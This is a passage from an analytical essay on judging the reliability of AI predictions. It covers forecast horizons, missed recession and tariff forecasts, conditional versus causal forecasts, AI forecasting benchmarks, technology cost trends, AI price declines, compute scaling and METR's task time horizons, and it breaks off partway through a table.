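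They also found that forecasters change their minds too slowly. When private forecasters changed a forecast by one point between October and April, they changed it by about another 0.35 points in the same direction between April and October. If they had taken in all the news the first time, the earlier change would not have predicted the later one. In recession years, forecasters revised faster and the pattern mostly disappeared, but they still didn't cut their forecasts enough.

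An and colleagues consider three explanations. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late, economic models rarely produce large swings, or the causes of recessions are themselves hard to predict. They may lack the incentive, since a false alarm can hurt their reputation more than a correct warning helps it. Or they may cling to what they already believe, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987.

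The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis hardly changed the results, so such unpredictable crises can't be the whole explanation. The missed booms count against the idea that forecasters are just afraid of announcing a recession, but they fit both a lack of information and a reluctance to change one's mind. The practical consequence for someone reading a forecast is the same in either case.

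### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) reviews its forecasting errors every June. According to the latest review, in *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), the bank's forecasts for 2025 were quite good. Its errors in forecasting growth one year ahead were well below their pre-pandemic average, after growth had been disappointing for most of 2021 to 2024. All its forecasts of average inflation in 2025 were within 0.1 percentage points of the result.

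The ECB's forecasts of growth for 2025 didn't steadily improve as the year approached. Those it made between mid-2023 and mid-2024 were fairly accurate. Then it started lowering them, and they were furthest off in March and June 2025. The ECB, like other forecasters, expected US tariffs to hurt exports and investment more than they did. Forecasting the effect of a policy is a separate task, and harder than forecasting a quantity that nobody is trying to change.

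The same thing happened to forecasts of world growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2025* (2025) forecast growth of 3.3% for 2025. After the tariff announcements, the April *World Economic Outlook* (2025) cut that forecast sharply, and the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2025* (2025) raised it to 3.0%. The *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January, estimates actual growth at 3.3%, the same as the original forecast. An and colleagues are right that forecasters usually revise too little, but in this case the IMF would have been more accurate if it had not revised its forecast.

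One year of accurate forecasts doesn't show that the content horizon is longer, because in a calm year the average would have been accurate too. Quartz compared the IMF's forecasts of world growth with the results from 1980 to 2021 and found that most were within a percentage point. The large errors came during downturns and in the two or three years before them.

The calm also ended in the euro area when war broke out in the Middle East toward the end of the first quarter of 2026 and pushed up oil prices. In June, the ECB expected second-quarter inflation to be 1.5 percentage points higher than it had forecast a year earlier. A small part of a quantity can cause most of the uncertainty about it. Energy makes up less than 10% of what euro-area households buy, by the ECB's measure, but surprises in energy prices caused about 60% of the ECB's short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70% in early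 2026.

### Levels, growth rates and turning points in AI claims

Breitung and Knüppel had up to 79 quarters of forecasts for each country and still worried about small samples, while many measures of AI have existed for only a few years. Some, such as prices, also have no stable average to compare a forecast with. Economists handle this by forecasting the rate of change instead of the level, but that doesn't make the record any longer. For most AI claims, we therefore have to borrow a content horizon from a similar quantity with a longer history. We choose that quantity by asking whether the claim is about a slow-moving level, a growth rate or a turning point.

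If a prediction is about a slow-moving level, such as the number of people in an occupation, today's figure is a good forecast for several years. We should first check that the level is slow-moving by dividing its typical yearly change by its current size. For the number of US radiologists, the result is about 1%. For the number of people using a new AI product, it could be several hundred percent, in which case today's figure is out of date within months.

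To forecast a growth rate in the wider economy more than about a year ahead, such as productivity growth in 2029, we should start from the long-run average. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did roughly this. Someone who forecasts 6% growth may be right, but recent growth figures can't justify the forecast. They need a cause that will still be operating in 2029. To judge whether a trend in AI could be that cause, we would have to examine that trend separately.

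If the claim is about a turning point, we should start from how often such turning points happen and be suspicious of any exact date. Amodei's unemployment forecast is of this kind. The better reasons to doubt it are that such turning points are rare and that it depends on a long chain of guesses. That few economists forecast anything similar is only weak evidence against it, because economists didn't forecast most recessions a year ahead either.

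A small change in wording can move a claim from one group to another. We can be fairly confident that "the number of accountants in the US in 2029 will be within 10% of today's number", because that number changes slowly. But "the number of accountants will start to fall in 2028" predicts a turning point, and it could easily be wrong even if AI eventually does most of accountants' work.

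## Checking how forecasts fare when one event must cause another

How far ahead a forecast looks is only one reason it can fail. For the number of accountants to start falling in 2028, something also has to cause the fall. We therefore also need evidence of how well people forecast the effect of one event on another. That evidence is fairly good for single links, because experiments have produced thousands of forecasts with known answers. For longer chains, we mostly have individual episodes, such as the US recession that most economists expected in 2023.

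### One link: the results of experiments

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a treatment, such as a cash payment or a reminder, and compare their outcomes with those of people who didn't receive it. The difference is the *treatment effect*. Forecasting it requires getting roughly one causal link right, from treatment to outcome, because the researchers make sure the treatment is offered, and other changes, such as a rise in food prices, affect both groups.

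*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested AI models on results that first became public after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access and based their forecasts on plans that researchers had registered in advance. After checking that each question matched a published result, Vivalt had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Only the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026 were a fair test of the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

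The errors are in standard deviations, which put test scores and incomes on the same scale by expressing each relative to how much it varies from person to person. One standard deviation of height among adult men is about seven centimeters, so Astra's median error of 0.053 would be less than half a centimeter.

| Forecast of the 862 effects | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
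| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

If we treat the other papers' average like the long-run average in a content horizon, Astra's R² is about 0.39. Part of the remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, because an experiment on a few hundred people measures the true effect imprecisely. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this imprecision, R² rises to about 0.55. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably well calibrated. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

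A second benchmark uses older studies of the same treatment. In a collection of 635 evaluations of development programs, predicting each study's result from other studies of the same treatment gave a median error of 0.093. The comparison is rough because those were different studies, but knowing what a treatment did elsewhere did not guarantee a close forecast.

The sample probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. It contains only studies with detailed plans and results that Vivalt could match to those plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Many of the effects were also small, so forecasting zero every time would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, only about twice Astra's.

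People can also forecast the results of experiments. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found across five studies that behavioral scientists had little advantage over simple models. Overestimation is a particular problem for chains of events, because slight exaggerations of each event's effect on the next compound into a large exaggeration of the first event's effect on the last.

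Social scientists did worse without an experiment to isolate the cause. Between May 2020 and April 2021, the Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments on predicting social changes, such as those in political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, the experts were no more accurate than simple statistical methods such as historical averages, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. A theory may correctly describe how isolation affects people's mood and still give a poor forecast of national mood, which many other things affect in the same months.

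### The recession that didn't arrive

Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5% to bring down inflation. In October 2022, economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal put the probability of a recession within twelve months at 63% on average. A statistical model at Bloomberg Economics put it at 100%, and Goldman Sachs put it at about 35%.

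The forecast rested on a chain that economics textbooks describe:

1. The central bank raises interest rates sharply.
2. People and companies borrow less and buy less of what they usually buy on credit.
3. The weakness spreads until total spending falls.
4. Employers cut enough jobs to turn the fall into a recession.

The first two steps happened. The rate on a 30-year mortgage rose from about 3% at the end of 2021 to more than 7%, and in 2023 Americans bought fewer existing homes than in any year since 1995. But the third step did not follow. US output grew by about 3% during 2023, and unemployment was 3.7% in December.

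Most American homeowners had fixed-rate mortgages, so higher rates didn't raise their monthly payments. Many households also still had savings from the pandemic, and government spending grew. Economists disagree about how much each mattered, but all three affected the same step, from a weak housing market to a fall in total spending.

Some also argued that a recession was *necessary*. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in June 2022 that bringing inflation down would take something like five years of unemployment above 5%. This assumed that only high unemployment could lower inflation, but recovering supply chains and falling energy prices could lower it too. Inflation dropped from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.4% in December 2023 while unemployment stayed below 4%.

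The survey's 63% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.40, and Bloomberg's 100% gets 1.00, the worst possible. The 12% base rate from the study of 63 countries by An and colleagues would have scored 0.01. This one miss proves that 100% was unreasonable, but not that 63% was. Economists usually fail to predict recessions a year ahead, and this time most of them predicted one that didn't happen.

### What the 2025 tariffs did

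On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs (import taxes) on goods from nearly every country. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, estimated that the year's tariffs would cut US growth in 2025 by 0.9 percentage points. The bank JPMorgan raised its probability of a recession to 60% and forecast that output would shrink.

| Link | Forecast in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
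| The announced tariffs take effect and stay | An average tariff of 22.5% (Budget Lab) | Importers were paying a little over 10% on average in late 2025 |
| Sellers pass the cost on to buyers | Consumer prices 2.3% higher than without the tariffs (Budget Lab) | Many imported goods became more expensive, but overall inflation was 2.7% in December, against 2.9% a year earlier |
| Buyers cut back enough to shrink the economy | Output down 0.3% over the year (JPMorgan) | Output up about 2% |

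The first link failed within a week, when the government suspended many of the new tariffs. In May it agreed with China to lower the highest ones, and JPMorgan then cut its recession probability to below 50%. If prices rise in proportion to the increase in tariffs, the Budget Lab's method would have given a price increase of about 1% for the tariffs that importers actually paid. Most of the gap between that and 2.3% comes from the government's changes to the tariffs, and the economists may have been about right on how tariffs affect prices.

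We can't judge a forecast of the tariffs' effect from the overall inflation rate, because inflation might have been lower still without them. Output might also have been higher. A boom in data-center construction, which had little to do with trade policy, raised investment in the same year. To judge the forecast, we need to estimate what would have happened without the tariffs, and economists can disagree about that long after the official figures are out.

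The forecasts still had some value. The IMF cut its forecast of US growth in 2025 from 2.7% to 1.8%, and actual growth was about 2.1%, so the cut made the forecast more accurate, unlike the cut to its world forecast.

Forecasters did better with Japan's sales-tax increases because the Japanese government had already decided on them. The American government was using its tariffs as a bargaining tool, so the first link was much less certain than it usually is after an official announcement.

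### Political experts over 25 years

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts, mostly about events one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting the economy or changes of leader or policy. Their accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, at a rate that depended on the subject. Reviewers often exaggerated these findings, which didn't show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

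In 1988 and 1997, some of the forecasters also answered questions about 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts could be scored only in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose two slow-changing subjects: the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Over 25 years, change had to occur in more than 5% but less than 25% of cases, so "nothing will change" was a strong naive forecast but not a certain one.

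Specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on borders in the shorter forecasts. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. A likely reason is that the chain leading to a nuclear test is long but visible. A government has to decide to build a weapon, produce the material, make a device and test it. Each step takes years, and some involve reactors and enrichment plants that outsiders can watch. A specialist in 1988 or 1997 knew which countries were already partway along. A border, by contrast, can change within months of a political crisis that nobody expected.

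The specialists' advantage also depended on how events turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge other weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. The study provides decent evidence that some 25-year forecasts contain information, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

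Forecasts like these also require people to add up risk over time. If an event has an independent chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% chance each year becomes 63.4% over a century. People who average the years get 1%, and people who add them get 100%.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is made on the assumption that one event has happened, while a *causal forecast* estimates what difference that event would make to another. Confusing the two is easy and can reverse the advice someone takes from a forecast.

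In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion if the pause passed, and 8% if it didn't. Read as a causal forecast, this means a pause would make a disaster almost eight times as likely.

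In the model's reasoning, however, the pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and Congress would pass it so quickly only after a terrible shock. That shock, rather than the pause, would probably cause the damage.

As a made-up example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock. The chance of a disaster is 70% after a shock and 5% otherwise, whether or not Congress passes the pause. Congress passes it 25% of the time after a shock and 0.2% of the time otherwise. About 87% of the worlds with a pause are worlds with a shock, so the chance of a disaster is 61% given a pause and 7% without one. This gap is nearly the same as the one in Claude's forecasts, even though the pause has no effect on disasters in this example.

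Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(B | A), the chance of B in worlds where A happened. They write the causal probability as P(B | do(A)), the chance of B if someone intervened to make A happen. The two are the same in a randomized experiment because the treatment is assigned at random, so getting it reveals nothing else about a person.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists raised their growth forecast by one percentage point when they assumed rapid AI progress. But a world with rapid AI progress is probably also one without a major war or a deep financial crisis, and growth would be higher in that world anyway, so the extra point doesn't isolate AI's effect. It could also understate that effect if the economists didn't fully imagine the world they were asked to assume.

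One remedy is to hold the shared causes fixed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) suggests that an AI could forecast the outcome separately for many combinations of circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in whether the supposed cause occurs. This works only if the forecaster has thought of the important shared causes. FutureSearch instead tells its AI to imagine advising a specific person who is about to make a hard-to-reverse decision. The company finds the resulting reasoning sensible but gives no accuracy scores for the causal forecasts.

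### How good AI forecasters are

On ordinary questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, AI forecasters have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of the ten best AI bots and a team of ten professionals. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports a gap of 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, but individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer.

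The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

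Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the institute, reports that it tested AI systems on conditional questions (those with an "if" in them) about a year before his November 2026 article. The systems did significantly worse on these questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Alexander gives no scores, and the models have since been replaced, so a new test the institute is preparing will be a better guide.

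This is compatible with Vivalt's results, in which AI did well at forecasting treatment effects, even though those are causal forecasts too. In an experiment, the researchers have already decided to give the treatment, so the forecaster can skip the hardest part, which is working out what kind of world would lead to it.

Scoring a causal forecast outside an experiment would require running history twice, with and without the cause. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, the institute's researchers Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities and fight. They gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. They then loaded the saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and played on. The models also had to forecast the altered game.

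In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 without any change. It was 0.165 when the question contained an "if" that changed nothing, so the wording wasn't the problem. When a civilization actually became a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. When told about the change, all nine models in the main comparison came a little closer to the truth than if they had kept their original forecasts, but they adjusted far too little.

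Forecasting further ahead made less difference than that. The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210, with a peak of 0.287 in between. We shouldn't rely heavily on this comparison, because the score of 0.360 comes from one model that is now a year old, Lee and colleagues call the altered games a demonstration, and those games may simply have been harder to predict.

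### More links, same date

Few studies vary the number of causal steps while holding the forecast horizon fixed. A proper test would take many outcomes due on the same date, some one causal step away and others three or four, and compare how well people forecast them. The Freeciv pilot comes closest, since it keeps the turn and the type of question the same and adds a cause, but it doesn't compare short chains with long ones. The recession and tariff forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they make chains look less reliable than a random sample would.

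There is therefore no basis for a rule such as "take off 20% for each link". We can still infer that the number of links matters separately from how far ahead a forecast looks. Economists went wrong about a recession within twelve months, while nuclear specialists kept some advantage over much longer periods. Part of the reason is logical, since an outcome that needs a further uncertain event can't be more likely than the events before it. Being right about early links is also weak evidence of being right about later ones, as economists who correctly expected a housing slump still went wrong about the recession.

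For an AI prediction, we look for a record that matches each link. An experiment might show that call-center staff handle more calls with an AI assistant. If another call center plans to give its staff a similar tool, a forecast of the effect on their output has good support. The company must then decide whether to dismiss some of them. That decision is closer to a government deciding whether to keep a tariff, and the experiment gives us almost no evidence about it. For that link, we would want to know what companies did the last time their staff became more productive.

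## Testing whether a trend or several separate causes support the claim

We need a record for each link only if the prediction depends on the chain. Some predictions are likely to come true anyway, because a steady trend is already moving the predicted quantity that way or because several separate causes each lead to the same outcome. We can use a trend to estimate how much the quantity will change and by when, often without knowing why. Separate causes explain why an outcome is hard to prevent, but we often can't tell from them when it will happen. The best-supported AI predictions have both a trend and several separate causes behind them.

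### How reliable cost trends are

The best-known trend in technology is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to production instead of time. The cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles.

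Suppose the cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls about 11% a year, and Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast. The forecasts differ when production growth changes. If factories stop expanding, for example, only Wright's law implies that the cost will fall more slowly. This seldom mattered in the historical data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Citing both laws in support of a forecast therefore provides little more evidence than citing one.

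To find out how large the errors get, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. Shocks last in this model. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price, and nothing pulls the price back to the old line. To forecast τ years ahead, we take today's value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. Measured in units of the typical yearly shock, the average squared error is then roughly:

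τ + τ²/m

When *m* is very small, the error is larger still. The τ term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate of change. The two are equal when τ = *m*, so someone who forecasts as far ahead as their data go back should expect twice the squared error that the shocks alone would cause.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from each point in the past, using only the data available then. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for these runs, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon.

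The test makes trends look slightly more reliable than they are. It excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Those exclusions were based on the whole record, which a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have had.

Solar panels are their worked example. In 2013 a watt of capacity cost $0.82, and over 33 years the price had fallen about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of about 15%. Putting these numbers into the full formula gives the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

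| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The top of the 2014 range is less than twice the bottom, while the top of the 2030 range is more than fifty times the bottom. Yet it becomes more certain over time that the price will be lower than in 2013, because the steady yearly declines add up faster than the shocks. By the end of 2023, panels sold for less than 20 cents a watt on the world market, well below the middle forecast but inside the range. Forecasters in 2013 had good grounds to predict that solar would be cheaper in 2030, but a specific price such as 15 cents a watt would have been close to a guess.

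Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest on average had the largest shocks. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. If it holds for AI, whose prices have fallen far faster than any in their data, we should give AI price forecasts very wide ranges.

### Outcomes with many routes

In 1983, the philosopher Elliott Sober described a different kind of support, which he called *equilibrium explanation*. We usually explain an event by tracing the causes that led to it. Sometimes we can instead show that it would have happened from almost any starting point, so the actual sequence of causes hardly matters.

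His example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. In a population of 100 males and 300 females that produces 600 young, the average male has six offspring and the average female has two, because each offspring has one father and one mother. A parent with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, so the tendency will spread and males will become more common. If males outnumber females, parents who have daughters have the advantage instead. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are about equal.

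We can predict the equal ratio without knowing how many males there were a thousand generations ago, or which epidemic killed some of them. We can't use this argument to predict how many generations the ratio will take to become equal. The argument also holds only under certain conditions. In some wasps, brothers mate with their sisters before the females leave, so a mother gains nothing from having more than a few sons, and she has mostly daughters.

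In a *removal test*, we list the companies, methods and inputs that support a prediction, then imagine the world without each one in turn. If removing one makes the outcome unlikely, it is a link in a chain, because nothing else could take its place.

A second cause is a real substitute only if it would survive whatever stopped the first. Five companies developing the same product count as five separate causes when the risk is bad management. If they all depend on the same factory, they count as only one when the risk is an earthquake, because it could stop them all.

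### The price of AI

Competition works on prices somewhat as Fisher's mechanism works on sex ratios. If a company charges far more for an AI model than the model costs to run, a rival can make money by charging less, and it doesn't matter which rival does so. In Roodman and Bye's data, the price of a given level of AI performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest competition as one reason for the slowdown, since it may already have removed the early premium.

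Their average fall of 13-fold a year therefore combines very different rates. The price of today's best performance is likely to fall faster over the next year than the price of a two-year-old model's performance. The rate also depends on the test, with prices falling 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold for one mathematics test and 24-fold for another. The estimates differ, but even the lowest means that prices fall by about two-thirds in a year.

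*The Price of Progress* attributes roughly a 3-fold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms. If the total yearly fall is 5- to 10-fold, hardware and competition together account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Prices would still fall quickly if we removed either group of causes.

The way Roodman and Bye measure the price also makes a rise less likely. They track the *cheapest* way to reach a score, so an expensive new model can't push the price up while an older, cheaper one stays on sale. The price would rise only if sellers withdrew the cheap models or charged more for them, for example because chips had become scarce.

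Nils H. Lehr, commenting under their article, objected that AI companies have been losing investors' money, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. Subsidies could well have made prices fall faster, but they cast less doubt on the direction, because better algorithms cut the real cost of running a model whoever pays for it. Another reader pointed out that a company using AI also pays for retries and for people to check the results, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. A forecast of the price of reaching a given test score therefore doesn't settle what finished, checked work will cost.

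### When the largest training run stopped growing

Between 2010 and 2024, the *training compute* of the largest AI models, the amount of calculation used to train them, grew four- to fivefold a year. Few trends in technology have been that fast for that long. Anyone who expected capability to rise mainly because companies' largest training runs kept growing would have had a problem in 2025.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It attached "extremely wide uncertainty" to the estimate because companies publish little about their training runs.

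The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score on it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models* came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models of the older type improved by only 6 points a year.

If the estimate is right, 2025 was a real-world removal test. Companies used reinforcement learning as a substitute for ever-larger training runs. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies also let models use more compute while answering.

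The experience of 2025 shows that AI progress didn't depend on one way of using compute. We can't tell from it whether AI can improve without more compute, because AI Futures Project found that other measures of compute grew mostly as it had expected. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" and counts both training compute and the compute that models use while answering, so what happened in 2025 is compatible with that view.

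Part of the gain could also happen only once. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount tenfold raises its total compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to nearly twice the original, and a third brings it to about eleven times the original. Progress that relies on such increases therefore gets expensive suddenly, though the company may find another way to make progress by then.

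### Task time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *task time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is how long the tasks take a person, and GPT-5 usually needs much less time.

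The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but the growth rate depends on when we start counting. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives three doubling times. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a fourth, four months, for METR's original plot, before an update in November 2026.

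| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth if it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer record | About 210 days | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold | 15-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold | 42-fold |
| METR's original plot, as Newsroom America reports it | About four months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

A two-year forecast based on the four-month doubling time is almost six times as high as one based on the longer record. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank when they used more years of data, which favors the longer record. But that argument assumes the underlying process stayed the same, and the arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to think it changed. A sensible forecast includes both numbers, and we should rely only on conclusions that hold for both.

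Measuring the horizon has become harder as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks, so its results gave little information about the upper limit of its ability. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. In November it published results on a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

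These problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

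### Whether the curve will bend

The fact that a trend has been steady is weak evidence that it will continue unless we know what has been keeping it going. METR found that an exponential fits its early data much better than a straight line does. But an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, looks the same until shortly before it bends. METR explains that small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling, so we can't tell from the curve whether a ceiling is near.

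Knowing the cause of a trend helps more, because it can suggest where the trend will weaken. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. If reinforcement learning has driven recent gains, we should expect slower progress where success is a matter of judgment. Early results are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report in which six leading models did some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

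*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from test scores with the lengths of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so the horizon on real work there was growing more slowly than projected. If the gap had stayed at a factor of 33, real work would only lag the projections by a fixed delay, which is about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

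METR doesn't dispute that its tasks differ from most jobs in being self-contained and having clear success criteria, and it found that AI does worse on messier work. Still, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of tasks AI can complete varies between them. The evidence therefore supports a forecast that AI will complete longer and longer software tasks that a computer can check, but it gives much weaker support to any date by which AI will do a week of an ordinary employee's work.

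A trend can also speed up. METR estimated this fall that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. Faster progress makes it safer to predict that capability will keep rising, but it makes any particular date less reliable, because the old growth rate no longer applies and the new one has lasted only a few months.

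### Chips, power and money

The trend in spending on compute can't last. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and finds that it grows about fourfold a year. At that pace it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years and exceed the output of the world economy in six. OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year, so it would take a little longer to reach that point.

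Chip supply will probably slow the trend sooner. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, by Epoch AI's count. If Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year and chip prices don't rise, its share of all AI compute will grow by about half every year. Anthropic can sustain that only by outbidding other buyers, and only until it holds most of the supply. Chip production is responding, though. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

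Signed contracts make compute over the next few years more predictable, much as Japan's announced tax increases made its inflation more predictable. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. But a contract is good evidence of future compute only if the buyer can pay, and OpenAI was counting on revenue it didn't yet have.

Funding a data center also doesn't guarantee it a grid connection. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites could wait up to seven years for power. A company can build somewhere else or generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis with portable gas turbines. So a slow utility delays one site without stopping the industry, unless the alternatives also run short, and large turbines already have waiting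 lists.

The table below applies the removal test to three claims about the next two years. The answers are judgments. The third column is about the software tasks that METR uses.

| What we remove | Does total AI compute keep growing? | Does the price of today's performance keep falling? | Does the task time horizon keep growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
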